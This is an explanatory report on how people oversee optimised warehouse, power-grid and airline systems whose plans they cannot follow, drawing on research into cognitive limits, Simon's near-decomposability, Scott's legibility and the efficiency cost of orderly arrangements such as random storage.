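# Overseeing optimised logistics and infrastructure that people cannot follow

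## What it means to be unable to follow an optimised system

Companies and public utilities now run much of their logistics and infrastructure on plans that software computes. A program chooses which robot carries which shelf across a warehouse, how much electricity each power plant produces over the next five minutes, or which crew flies which aircraft after a storm. A shift manager, dispatcher or control-room engineer still answers for the results, but often cannot trace how the program arrived at its plan, and sometimes does not have time to read the whole plan before it expires. Human oversight then consists of what these people can still do, such as checking a plan against stated requirements, questioning it, replacing part of it, or running the operation by hand when the software fails.

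These systems are already large. Amazon's April 2026 letter to shareholders reports over one million robots that help to stow, pick, sort and move goods in its fulfilment centres. When Amazon announced the millionth in mid-2025, it counted more than 300 facilities. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, uses software that revises its dispatch every five minutes. *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (Drake, 2026) reports more than 1,460 generating units and over 27 million customers in ERCOT's region. Airlines use optimisers to build crew schedules, and *New era in crew pairing* (Aircraft IT, 2025), a vendor's account, reports that Eurowings was the first airline to adopt Lufthansa Systems' latest program for this. *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies, Duque and colleagues, 2026) describes a collaboration with Google, begun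 in 2019, on software that rearranges aircraft, passengers and crew together after a disruption. Parcel carriers use related methods to plan delivery routes, and cloud companies use them to steer traffic through their networks.

### A warehouse and its plan

In a robotic warehouse of the kind Amazon runs, goods sit in movable shelving units called pods. A robot drives under a pod, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who stays at a workstation and takes out the item a customer ordered. The pod then goes back. Software decides where each item goes when it arrives, often in an arrangement that looks random to a visitor, and spreads copies of the same product over several pods. It also decides which order to pick next, from which pod and at which workstation, and which robot carries the pod.

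In *Robotic warehousing operations*, Barnhart, Jacquillat and Schmid (2024) present a mathematical model of part of this problem, which they worked on with Amazon Robotics. It is a research model, not the company's live software. It takes the storage locations as given and leaves each robot's exact path to a lower layer of control. Every rule in the model is published, so outsiders can read it and we can use it to define some terms.

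The objective is the quantity that the software has to make as large or as small as possible. Here it has to maximise the number of items that workers pick in a fifteen-minute window. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. All the items of one order must reach the same workstation. A workstation may have at most four orders open at once, and an order with several items counts as open from the first pick to the last. Each pick and each change of pod takes a worker some time, and the work has to fit into the time available. A pod cannot supply more units than it holds, and an intersection in the aisles has room for only so many pods. A plan assigns a workstation to every order it fulfils, a pod to every item and a timetable to every pod. The optimiser is the program that searches for the plan with the best objective value among those that meet every constraint.

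Nothing in this set-up favours a plan that makes sense to a person. A human planner might finish one order before starting the next, or keep each product in one place, partly because such habits make the floor easy to supervise. These habits don't affect the optimiser's plan unless somebody writes them into the objective or the constraints, as somebody did with the cap of four open orders, which limits the load on the worker. By default, the optimisation does not account for legibility, which here means how easily a person can see how a system is arranged and predict what it will do. The political scientist James C. Scott popularised the term in writing about states.

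### Size, speed and interdependence

A person can lose track of an optimised system because it makes too many decisions, makes them too quickly, or makes each one depend on the others. These problems often occur together, but they have different remedies.

The easiest obstacle to understand is size. Ten orders and three workstations allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways of allocating the orders. An experienced person can find a decent allocation by eye but can't tell by eye whether it is the best. The full-size case in Barnhart and colleagues' paper has 1,000 orders, 20 workstations, 3,360 pods and 200,000 items, over thirty half-minute periods. Written out, it has about 22.9 million yes-or-no variables and 120.5 million constraints. A person looking at one variable per second, day and night, would need almost nine months to get through a plan covering 15 minutes.

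That comparison is a little unfair, because nearly all the variables come out as "no". The rest would make a list of perhaps a few thousand entries, which a patient person could read. But justifying an entry such as "order 412 goes to workstation 7" means comparing it with the alternatives that the optimiser passed over, and those number in the millions. The search method makes this worse. Standard solvers could not produce a useful plan even for a toy warehouse with two workstations, so Barnhart and colleagues start from a workable plan and improve it in pieces. The program frees a small part of the plan (up to twenty orders, thirty pods, one or two workstations and two or three minutes), finds the best arrangement of that part with everything else fixed, and moves on to another part. The final plan is the result of a sequence of these changes, with no chain of reasoning from the orders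 to the plan that a person could examine.

The Texas grid shows the problem of speed more clearly. Every five minutes since December 2025, ERCOT's software has jointly decided how much electricity each plant or battery delivers and how much capacity it holds back as a reserve against sudden shortfalls. Before the change, the real-time market optimised only energy and took reserves as fixed from the day before. For every unit it can direct, the software now compares what a megawatt is worth as energy with what it is worth as reserve. If a battery's megawatt would be worth 40 dollars as energy and 55 as reserve, the battery should hold it back. A newcomer could follow that comparison in a minute, but an operator who wanted to look at all 1,460 units before the next dispatch would have about a fifth of a second for each. During a two-hour test on the live grid in September 2025, which ERCOT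 (2025) described to its board, the control room would have gone through about two dozen of these rounds, with measurements every four seconds in between.

Speed alone does not make a decision impossible to explain. With the records and an afternoon, an analyst could probably work out why one battery was held in reserve at 10:40, but by then the electricity would already have flowed.

Extra time helps much less when the difficulty is interdependence. Barnhart and colleagues illustrate their model with a single workstation and two orders, one of three items and one of two. One pod holds an item for each order, and in their plan it arrives third. The worker takes from it the last item of the first order and the first item of the second, so four pods supply all five items and no more than one order is ever open. A supervisor who asks why that pod came third rather than first cannot find the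 reason by examining the pod alone. Had it come first, either both orders would have been open together or the robot would have had to bring the pod twice. Its place in the queue depends on the contents of the other three pods and on the cap on open orders. With thousands of pods, explaining the place of one tends to require explaining nearly the whole plan.

Pods also compete for space. To account for this, the model lists the shortest routes that a pod might take. If nine out of twenty run through an intersection at a given moment, the model counts the pod as taking up 0.45 of a place there, and another pod on an unrelated errand may have to wait or come from elsewhere. The results suggest that a simpler model without these interactions would perform worse. Plans that accounted for congestion raised throughput by over ten per cent compared with a version that ignored it.

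The dependence also extends over time. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, study robots that receive a new task whenever they finish the last one. No single decision causes a jam. A route that looks sensible now can contribute to one several minutes later, so a planner that only avoids the next collision does badly.

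Companies can reduce interdependence by splitting the problem into parts. In *Context-Aware Synthesis of Optimization Pipelines for Warehouse Optimization*, Bischoff, Meyer and colleagues (2026) distinguish four linked decisions in warehouses where people walk to the shelves: where to take each article from, which orders to combine in one tour, what path the tour follows, and which picker walks it and when. Some models treat several of these decisions together, but firms often solve them separately because different departments are responsible for them or because data are missing. Each department then has a problem its staff can understand. Bischoff and colleagues describe which of these splits preserve most of the solution quality as an open research question.

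### Rules that people wrote and rules that a network learned

Everything so far concerns classical optimisers, the systems this report most often deals with. People wrote the rules for these systems, and the rules can be understood even though the plans are hard to follow. The constraints in the warehouse model fill about a page, and each can be stated in plain language. If an order were split between two workstations, an engineer could point to the line that forbids it.

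A learned policy is a trained neural network that takes in the current state of a system and outputs an action. Nobody writes its rules. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its actions earn a high score, and a person can learn very little from reading those numbers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) describes a policy that decides when to slow the stations that label parcels and feed them onto conveyors, which clog if they receive too many. A supervisor could write a simple rule for this, such as slowing down when the belt is four-fifths full. The network's rule can't be stated so briefly, even though it governs one simple quantity, so a system can be opaque without being large or having many interacting parts. By the paper's estimate, the best policy beat the existing practice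 and slowed the stations for shorter periods. However, part of the evaluation used a second learned model to simulate the conveyors, and a supervisor who doubted the result would find that model hard to interpret too.

Amazon Robotics has built much larger models. *DeepFleet* (2025) presents four neural networks, with between 13 million and 900 million parameters, trained on the recorded movements of warehouse robots to predict what a fleet will do next. One of them needs only about 20 milliseconds per step, fast enough for a control loop that runs several times a second, but it was also the least accurate of the four. Amazon said in mid-2025 that DeepFleet would coordinate the robots and cut their travel time by ten per cent. The paper's experiments measure prediction, and it describes routing and rescheduling as future applications, so the ten per cent figure is Amazon's claim and the paper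 does not test it.

In practice the two kinds mix, and it matters which part is learned. In the system that Zheng and colleagues built, a network ranks the robots by priority, and a conventional planner then finds a path for each robot in turn, keeping it clear of those ranked above it. Written rules therefore prevent collisions, while the network determines which robots give way. In simulated warehouses, this achieved on average 25 per cent more throughput than random rankings. The researchers also mapped the rankings and found that the network tends to favour robots stuck in crowded areas, which lets the crowd disperse. This finding is useful, but it describes a tendency in tests, not a rule that the network must obey. Barnhart and colleagues use learning more modestly, to guess which part of the plan is worth reworking next. A bad guess there wastes computing time and may leave a worse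 plan, but it cannot put five open orders at a workstation.

### Inspection, verification and intervention

Saying that somebody "can't oversee" a system may mean that they can't inspect its plans, verify them or intervene. Inspection means looking at a plan or its workings to understand why the plan takes the form it does. Verification means establishing that a plan has a stated property, whether or not anyone understands the plan. Intervention is any human act that changes what the system does: a stop, an override that replaces one decision while the system keeps running, or a takeover in which people run the operation themselves.

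A person may have one of these without the others. A supervisor who doesn't know why order 412 went to workstation 7 can still use a short program to check that no workstation has more than four open orders in any period. This doesn't require understanding the search that produced the plan. But the check shows only that the plan meets the constraint tested, and a plan can meet every written constraint while causing harm that nobody thought to forbid.

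The analyst in Texas who reconstructs last week's dispatch is in the opposite position, able to inspect the decisions but too late to change them. ERCOT's design also gives operators fewer occasions to act, and its launch announcement lists a reduction in manual actions and commitments among the benefits (ERCOT, 2025). That may well be an improvement if the software makes fewer mistakes than the operators did.

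Intervention can be the easiest of all, since pressing a stop button takes no understanding. The effects of an override are harder to judge because the system's decisions depend on one another. If the supervisor moves order 412 from workstation 7 to workstation 8, its pods will already be on their way to 7, workstation 8 may now have a fifth order open, and traffic through the intersections will change. Without a fresh check, the supervisor cannot tell whether the new plan is permissible, let alone better.

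Control rooms combine these abilities in different proportions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) compares electricity grids, railways and air traffic, where operators choose from a very large set of possible actions, often in real time. Grid engineers who face an overloaded line still rely largely on experience and simulation to find a remedy, with little automated help. They understand the remedies they try but can try only a few. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room, presents evidence for and against a range of options and leaves the choice to the engineer. People remain most directly involved in air traffic control, where human operators bear the ultimate responsibility for safety. Airspace capacity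 is limited mainly by how many aircraft controllers can monitor, and traffic is forecast to grow by about two per cent a year.

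## Why people prefer orderly arrangements

People shelve books by author, lay out streets at right angles and keep each product in its own aisle, so a warehouse that scatters copies of one product across the floor can look like a mess. One explanation is that human memory and attention are limited, and order reduces how much of each people need. Another is Scott's argument that officials impose order so that they can tax and control what they govern. The difference matters for oversight because if order mainly serves distant managers, software that reports to them may be an adequate substitute, but if it mainly serves the people who work inside a system, they all lose an aid to memory and attention when it is removed.

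### How many things a person can relate at once

Even a few interdependent variables can be too many for people to follow. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, gave 30 academics and graduate students bar graphs of made-up data on everyday topics and asked them to choose the wording that matched each graph. The participants came from psychology and computer science and had experience in reading such data. One graph might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. This is a two-way interaction, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. If the pattern also depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way, and the reader has to think about how a difference between differences changes.

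Interactions suit the purpose because they are hard to solve a piece at a time. Leaving out one variable changes what the rest of the graph means. Problems with more variables also have more bars and words, so the researchers kept the amount of material as constant as they could. For instance, they compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had eight bars in total. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way problems. Participants did no better than chance on five-way problems, and Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process.

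This study was small and its participants were reading unfamiliar graphs, so a dispatcher with twenty years in one control room is in a better position than they were. But even Barnhart and colleagues' small example, with two orders and four pods, comes close to the limit.

When it announced the result, the University of Queensland (2005) added that confidence dropped along with performance, so the participants seem to have noticed that they were struggling. Halford was more concerned that overloaded workers might then fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves something out. He thought this most likely under time pressure or when circumstances combine in an unusual way. The experiment did not test that prediction, but it is plausible for a control room.

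People get round the limit by chunking, or treating several things as one. *How many variables can we track?*, a blog post on the research, gives the example of a baker for whom "cream butter, sugar and egg together" is a single step. Halford's problems also allowed a little chunking, because their wording encouraged participants to treat "prefers fresh to frozen" as one thing. But a chunk only helps while the problem doesn't depend on what is inside it. If the mixture curdles, the baker has to think about butter, sugar and egg separately again. A shift manager can think of "aisle 4" as a unit if its pods mostly serve the same few orders, but doing so leaves out important connections if the pods serve orders all over the floor.

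### Systems that come in parts

Whether chunking works therefore depends on the system as well as the person. It works best for systems that Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called nearly decomposable. Such a system is made of parts, with strong interactions inside each part and weak interactions between them, so a person can study each part alone.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose three rooms contain eight cubicles in total, each starting at a different temperature. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach nearly the same temperature, almost regardless of the temperatures in the other rooms. The differences between rooms even out over several days, and during that time an observer can learn everything of interest from one thermometer per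 room.

Simon also stated the condition mathematically. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference, and arrange these rates in a square table that keeps cubicles in the same room next to each other. The large numbers then form blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and every number outside the blocks is below some small value ε. Any system with such a table behaves like the building. In the short run, each part acts almost independently of the others, and in the long run it responds only to their overall state. In the building, an observer can therefore replace the eight cubicle temperatures with three room temperatures and lose very little information.

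Simon thought that people store knowledge in the same nested form. Someone asked to draw a face almost always starts with the outline, adds the eyes, nose and mouth, and then adds pupils and lashes. This scheme leaves out relations between a detail of one feature and a detail of another, and untrained people tend to miss them when they draw. Two pods that serve unrelated orders but meet at the same intersection are related in this way.

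If important systems exist that are complex without being nested in this way, Simon wrote, they may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". He saw that this cast doubt on his own evidence, because people may understand the world because it comes in parts, or they may notice only the aspects that do. He left the question open but gave a reason to think that parts really are common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each build watches of 1,000 pieces, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever the telephone rings. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora makes stable units of ten pieces, then joins the units ten at a time. Simon estimated that if there is one chance in a hundred of a call while either man adds a piece, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. (An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives closer to 2,000, which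 doesn't affect the point.) Things that have to survive interruptions while they grow, such as organisms and empires, should therefore tend to consist of stable parts.

A warehouse plan that a program computes from scratch every few minutes doesn't grow in this way, so the parable gives no reason to expect it to divide into parts. Other writers doubt that Simon's picture holds so widely even for the systems he had in mind. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on his work, calls the picture "decidedly pre-chaos" and suggests that many complexity theorists would now reject it for social processes. An introduction to a republication of *The architecture of complexity* questions his hope that links cutting across the hierarchy matter little. Both are impressions and don't establish how strong such links usually are. In a warehouse, engineers can at least measure this by planning the parts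 separately and seeing how much worse the result is.

### Order as a short description

Order also reduces what a person has to remember. If a shelf holds 1,000 items in alphabetical order, a newcomer who knows the rule can find any item in about ten looks by halving the remaining stretch each time. If the order is arbitrary, the newcomer has to check 500 items on average or keep a table of where everything is. A table that picks out one of the 1,000! possible orders needs log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 bits, or about 8.5 bits per item.

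Simon made the same observation with a square of 64 letters. He could describe the whole square in 35 symbols because small blocks of letters recurred in it. He called this property redundancy, and it lets a reader who knows some of the structure infer the rest. Redundancy also makes mistakes visible. Anybody can see that paprika doesn't belong between apples and apricots, but on the arbitrary shelf they would have to check the table to find a misplaced jar.

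The 8,530 bits take up just over a kilobyte, which is negligible for a computer, but a person would have to learn them as a thousand separate facts. Alphabetical order therefore helps human readers far more than it helps software. A company whose software keeps the table can arrange its shelves for some other purpose, such as shorter trips, which is one reason efficient systems may look messy.

A short description is useful when people can apply it in their heads, which is why alphabetical order makes a shelf legible. An optimal warehouse plan also has a short description: it is the highest-scoring plan that meets a page of constraints, given the day's orders and stock. But people can't use that description to work out where a single pod goes without running the search.

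### Right angles

In *Why things look the way they do*, Brown (2025) uses similar reasoning to explain how rooms and streets look. He argues that people fill their surroundings with objects that are easy to name, give them plain flat surfaces and line them up along three axes at right angles, which he calls a Cartesian grid. The brain has to work out where things are from flat images and an estimate of depth. When everything follows the same axes, the positions are easier to work out and remember. People rely on the grid enough to misjudge the size of anyone standing in an Ames room, a distorted room that looks rectangular from one viewpoint.

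Brown cites experiments in which people detected horizontal and vertical lines more readily than slanted ones and remembered them better, and others in which brain areas that handle whole scenes responded more strongly to shapes with parallel lines and right angles. The claim that people build in grids for this reason is conjecture. Brown argues against the obvious alternative, that flat surfaces are cheap, by pointing out that smooth ceilings cost extra and that poor rural houses may lack them. That is a fair argument about ceilings, but it doesn't address two other reasons for right angles. Walls stand up best when they are vertical, and boxes pack together without gaps, which would matter in a warehouse even if nobody looked at it.

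The influence could also run in the opposite direction, and people may see right angles well because they grew up among them. *Seeing the forest in order and the trees in disorder* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) mentions a study of the Himba, a traditional people, in which exposure to an urban environment was associated with more attention to overall shapes than to details. This suggests that surroundings can affect perception, though attention to overall shapes is not the same as sensitivity to right angles. Brown's own survey consists of photographs he took hourly for twelve hours on holiday in Genoa. He acknowledges that his method is partly anecdotal and that the ideas need testing, including on people outside Western cultures.

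### Whether people like what is easy to take in

Usefulness may not fully explain this preference, since people also say tidy things look nice. Psychologists have linked this liking to fluency, the ease with which a person processes something, such as by perceiving or recalling it. In *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman (2024) review and revise the theory that fluency is pleasant in itself, perhaps because it usually signals that something is familiar or that thinking is going well.

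The theory has a good deal of experimental support. When experimenters made simple pictures easier to process, by showing them for longer or with sharper contrast, participants liked them more. Easier pictures also produced more activity in the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile. People tend to prefer symmetrical designs, typical examples of a category and things they have seen before, all of which are easy to process. Fluency also affects belief. In other experiments, participants were more likely to judge a statement true if it was repeated or easier to read. A supervisor might likewise trust a tidy plan more than it deserves, although those experiments tested sentences, not plans.

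*Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (Husselman, Filho and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have only occasionally found that liking falls steadily as things become more complex. In several studies liking peaked at middling complexity, and in others it rose with complexity. If ease were all that mattered, liking should fall steadily. George Birkhoff's formula from the 1920s and 1930s, M = O/C, which Brown cites, also implies a steady fall, because it defines an object's aesthetic value M as its order O divided by its complexity C.

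Husselman and colleagues favour a two-stage account, in which viewers' first, automatic reaction is to prefer what is simple, but those who look longer and make sense of a complex picture can end up liking it more. In an earlier experiment they describe, participants rated abstract artworks of high and low complexity. They found the complex works more beautiful than the simple ones only when they could see meaning in them fairly easily. Husselman and colleagues' own experiments used graffiti that previous viewers had graded for interest, and participants liked the higher-graded pictures more. This is weaker evidence, because we would expect people to like pictures that others found interesting.

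Yoo and colleagues now accept that people sometimes value difficulty, and that how easy something is depends on what a person is trying to do. In one experiment, participants liked androgynous faces when they only had to detect faces, but disliked them when they had to sort faces into male and female. By analogy, a random-looking shelf should bother a worker who has to find things on it more than one who follows directions on a screen, though these studies did not test shelves.

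Research on untidy surroundings is less conclusive than it first appears. Li and colleagues cite studies that link disorder with anxiety, depression and a feeling of powerlessness. Some of the strongest figures come from a survey of 2,482 adults in Illinois, which measured neighbourhood disorder as noise, dirt and a lack of safety, so they are weak evidence about storage. Better evidence comes from a series of laboratory and field experiments in which people felt a greater need for order in disordered settings. However, participants in a messy room thought of more creative uses for ping-pong balls than those in a tidy one. People also differ in how much structure they want.

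In Li and colleagues' three experiments, students who saw or imagined orderly scenes paid more attention to the overall shape of a figure, while those given disorderly scenes paid more attention to its parts. The effect did not carry over to the other task in the experiments, which involved sorting things into categories, so it may not carry over to the work of supervisors, who need to see the overall pattern.

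### Order that serves officials

None of this research considers who decides on an arrangement, which is the question Scott begins with in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). His first example is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. The rulers wanted to know how much money their forests could yield each year. The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, and Beckmann used the number left over to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size held. An official could then use their tables to estimate the timber and revenue of a whole forest without leaving his office.

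The tables covered only commercial wood. Villagers used leaves for fodder and thatch, fruit for food, bark and roots for medicine, and sap for resin, but none of that brought the state revenue. The foresters then changed the forest to fit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Crews with little skill could now manage a forest by following a few rules, and a chief forester could supervise it from maps.

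Planting only Norway spruce worked very well for a long time. The trees grew fast and sold well, and since one crop could take eighty years to mature, several generations of foresters saw mainly the benefits. Villagers lost their grazing, food and medicines much sooner. The damage to the timber became obvious after the second planting, and Scott quotes an estimate that output fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Trees of one species and one age were vulnerable to pests and storms. The soil had become poorer without undergrowth and fallen wood, and the first crop had apparently grown so well because it used up nutrients the old forest had accumulated.

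Scott calls the story a parable, and chose it because it fits his argument. The story shows that imposed order can destroy something its planners didn't know they depended on, but not how often this happens.

He also argues that local arrangements often contain know-how that outsiders mistake for disorder. In his essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), he describes a road between two towns in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so each name tells residents where the road goes. Several other towns have a Durham Road, which would be a serious problem for an ambulance dispatcher. The state calls the road Route 77, a name that serves what Scott calls the official "stranger", who deals with many places and knows none of them well. As standard names replace local ones, people have less use for the knowledge that the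 local names recorded. Scott expects large companies to simplify in the same way, but only where it is profitable.

People can also be in danger when officials cannot easily see how they are treated. In a reply for Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Brad DeLong described tenants in the late Roman world whose landlord, Flavius Apion, had armed men beat them when they displeased him. The emperor disapproved of such private forces but could do little, partly because Apion also headed the imperial bureaucracy. An official who can see what is going on may be people's only protection against a powerful neighbour, and the same could apply to warehouse staff whose supervisor mistreats them.

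### What would separate the explanations

The two explanations overlap. Scott's officials need tables because nobody can take in a whole forest, and Scott says they could survey all of it at once only by narrowing their attention to saleable wood. An official has the same mental limits as a villager but has far more ground to cover and less experience of any of it. Levy (2010), in a letter on Scott's essay, observes that planners who lack knowledge reshape the world until they can know enough of it for their purposes, and that they often succeed. On this reading, imposed order takes simple forms because of cognitive limits, and the people with power decide which simple forms are used.

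The two accounts do conflict over what people would do if they had nobody to report to. If Brown is right, people should arrange things in grids even in their own living rooms. Scott's account suggests that people who know a place well can manage without any order that a stranger would recognise. According to Scott, straight rows of trees also came to be seen as beautiful after managers had come to depend on them, whereas the fluency theory predicts that people would have liked them from the start. It is hard to use this difference to decide between the accounts, because Yoo and colleagues report that people come to like unusual patterns after enough exposure, and foresters who spent their careers among straight rows might have acquired the taste that way.

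Scott's best evidence that the state was responsible comes from surnames. In Florence's 1427 tax census, a third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a fifth in smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. Rural and urban people had the same capacity for memory, so a general mental limit can't explain the difference by itself, and Scott attributes it to the reach of the administration. But cities also contain more strangers and more people who share a first name, so residents may have needed surnames for their own purposes. A fairer test would compare towns of similar size to see whether surnames spread earlier in those that tax officials visited more often.

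Researchers could run an experiment in a warehouse where scattered storage is faster than tidy storage. They would ask people to choose between the two, and randomly vary whether each person has a device that locates every item and whether they have to report on other people's work. If mental limits explain the preference for tidy storage, the device should remove most of it. If Scott is right, people who have to report on others should want tidy storage more than those who don't, even when both groups have the device. If people who have the device and don't have to report still prefer tidy storage, that would suggest they like order for its own sake.

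## What an orderly arrangement costs

A company that keeps its shelves tidy to help its staff may end up with longer trips or wasted space. The price of legibility is how much worse the best plan people can follow performs on the objective than the best known plan. For an objective to be minimised, such as distance, the price is (L − B)/B, where L is the value for the best plan people can follow and B is the value for the best known plan. If the shortest delivery route that drivers can remember is 105 km and the shortest known route is 100 km, the price is 5 per cent.

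Both numbers are less certain than they look. Someone may later find a better plan, which would lower B and raise the price of order. L depends on what counts as easy to follow and on how hard people have looked for a good simple plan. A company that compares its new optimiser with a careless old routine, rather than with a good simple plan, will overstate that price.

### Squares in a box

One well-studied puzzle is to fit a given number of squares, each with sides of length 1, into the smallest possible square box. Sixteen squares exactly fill a box of side 4 in four rows of four, so no smaller box would hold them. Seventeen squares in straight rows need a box of side 5, which has room for eight more. *Packing Unit Squares in Squares* (Friedman, 2009) describes a packing that John Bidwell found in 1998, which fits seventeen squares into a box of side about 4.6756. Its squares sit at three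 different angles with uneven gaps between them. Straight rows therefore need a box with sides about 7 per cent longer and an area about 14 per cent larger.

The student essay *How many Squares would a Square-packer pack if a Square-packer could pack Squares?*, on Tom Rocks Maths, reports that social media users find such packings "deeply unsettling". It also calls Bidwell's packing optimal, but nobody has proved this, and MathWorld's *Square Packing* does not list 17 among the proven cases. The forum post *Another better lower bound for n=17 square packing* offers a proof that no box with a side below 4.5058 can hold 17 squares, though according to the post no journal has reviewed it. If the proof is right, straight rows need a box with a side at most 11 per cent longer than the best possible packing does.

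The price varies a good deal even within this puzzle:

| Number of squares | Side with straight rows | Best known side | Price of straight rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2.7071 | 10.8% |
| 10 | 4 | 3.7071 | 7.9% |
| 11 | 4 | 3.8771 | 3.2% |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 17 | 5 | 4.6756 | 6.9% |
| 272 | 17 | 16.9915 | 0.05% |

Packing 272 unit squares into a grid of side 17 leaves a whole row empty, but the best known arrangement shortens the side by less than a hundredth of a unit.

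When 11 unit squares are packed into a larger square, requiring them all to lie in one direction adds much more to the larger square's side than requiring simple angles. Stromquist's *Packing 10 or 11 Unit Squares in a Square* (2003) describes the best packing then known, which Walter Trump found in 1979. It has a side of 3.877 and tilts some squares by about 40.182°. If every square has to lie either straight or at exactly 45°, the side grows to about 3.886, or by 0.2 per cent, and anyone with a set square could lay out the arrangement. If every square has to lie in the same direction, the side grows by 3.2 per cent.

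For 47 years, Trump's packing was the best known, but nobody had proved it optimal. In September 2026, an AI-assisted proof appeared online. *An exact formula for optimal axis-parallel packing of eight squares* (2026) cites a version of that proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

### A cube solved in stages

Orderly methods add far more extra work on Rubik's cube. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki and colleagues proved by computer that 20 turns are enough to solve any position, and most positions need 17 or 18. Fast human methods take around 50, at least 150 per cent more than necessary.

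The most popular of these methods makes a cross on one face, completes the first two layers, turns the last layer's pieces the right way up and then moves them to their places. The solver can see the goal of each stage and memorise the sequences of turns that reach it. This suits people's limited working memory, but it takes extra turns because every stage has to preserve or restore the work of the earlier ones. A shortest solution doesn't have to do this, and the cube usually looks scrambled until the last few turns.

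However, competitors are timed, and a person who looked for a 20-turn solution would spend far more time thinking than they saved on turns. The staged method may well be the fastest one a person can use, but it has no advantage for a machine that can compute short solutions quickly.

### How random storage works

Amazon gave up tidy shelves long before it had robots. Quartz's *This company built one of the world's most efficient warehouses by embracing chaos* describes how this worked in about 2018. In a traditional warehouse, a worker with a box of toothpaste looks up where toothpaste is kept and takes the box there. At Amazon, the worker opens the box and puts each tube wherever there is room, scanning a barcode on the tube and another on the shelf, so fifty tubes may end up in fifty places. When a customer orders toothpaste, the software can choose a tube near a worker already collecting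 something else.

Scattering copies of an item shortens the walk to the nearest one, as a rough calculation shows. On an open square floor 100 metres a side, a picker at a random spot is on average about 52 metres from a single toothpaste shelf at another random spot. If fifty tubes are scattered at random, the nearest is on average between 7 and 8 metres away. Aisles make real distances longer, but the distance to the nearest copy still shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of copies. The customer's second item is also more likely to be close by.

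Random storage saves space too. A dedicated shelf stands partly empty until the next delivery, whereas under random storage new stock can go in any gap. The benefit depends on the business. Amazon sells tubes one at a time, so it has to open the box anyway, but a wholesaler that ships whole boxes to shops gains little from opening them. Daniel Theobald, who co-founded a warehouse robotics company, told Quartz that about half of warehouses used random storage, up from about a fifth twenty years earlier.

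The arrangement relies on a database that records which shelf holds each item and updates whenever a worker adds or removes one. In a robotic warehouse, the software also has to track where the shelves are, because a robot usually returns a shelf to a different spot. Without the database, a worker has to search for an item, can't tell whether any are left and can't spot one that is out of place. If somebody forgets to scan an item, it is effectively lost.

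Even with a working database, disorder can slow people down. An article from the Tuck School of Business describes research by Santiago Gallino and Robert Batt with an online retailer. The retailer's software sent pickers to the right rack, but they then had to find the item, such as one bikini among jackets, blouses and dresses. The search took longer on densely packed racks, and experienced pickers were faster. Most warehouses assign each item to the nearest picker, without accounting for this search time. When Gallino and Batt simulated assignments that also took account of how full the rack was and how experienced the picker was, productivity rose by 4.7 per cent.

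A warehouse may not need to scatter everything. Yuan, Cezik and Graves (2017), in *Stowage Decisions in Multi-Zone Storage Systems*, simulated a warehouse with 100 products in six zones, each with a fixed picking capacity. Expected demand was 2,000 units, about 90 per cent of what the zones could handle together. The researchers compared several ways of dividing up the stock:

| Where each product goes | Share of demand unmet |
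|---|---|
| One zone, chosen at random | 15.61% |
| One zone, whichever has the least expected work | 0.63% |
| Two zones, chosen at random | 0.00% |
| Two neighbouring zones in a ring (1 and 2, 2 and 3, … 6 and 1) | 0.01% |
| Two random zones for the 20 most popular products, one for the rest | 0.18% |
| Two random zones for 20 products chosen at random, one for the rest | 7.82% |

Keeping each product in one random zone did badly because some zones got too much of the popular stock, while pickers elsewhere had spare time. Storing each product in two zones nearly eliminated the problem, and the ring, a regular pattern that a supervisor could draw, did almost as well as random pairs. Even at 99 per cent of capacity, the ring left 1.37 per cent of demand unmet, compared with 1.09 per cent for random pairs. Splitting stock takes work, because someone has to open each case and sort the units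 into separate containers, so splitting only the bestsellers is attractive.

The simulation began with an empty warehouse, ignored limits on space and covered a single period, so its percentages are not forecasts for a real warehouse. It measured only how evenly the work was divided among zones. Scattering stock also shortens trips within a zone, which may justify spreading it more widely.

### What Amazon measured

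Amazon's best-documented gain came from changing how software chooses among scattered items. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers Enables Humans and Robots* (Allgor, Cezik and Chen, 2023) compares a new picking algorithm with the one it replaced. The older algorithm selected orders strictly by when they were due, then assigned each pick to a pod and a workstation based on the estimated distance the robots would travel. A supervisor who asked why an order came next could be told simply that it was due first.

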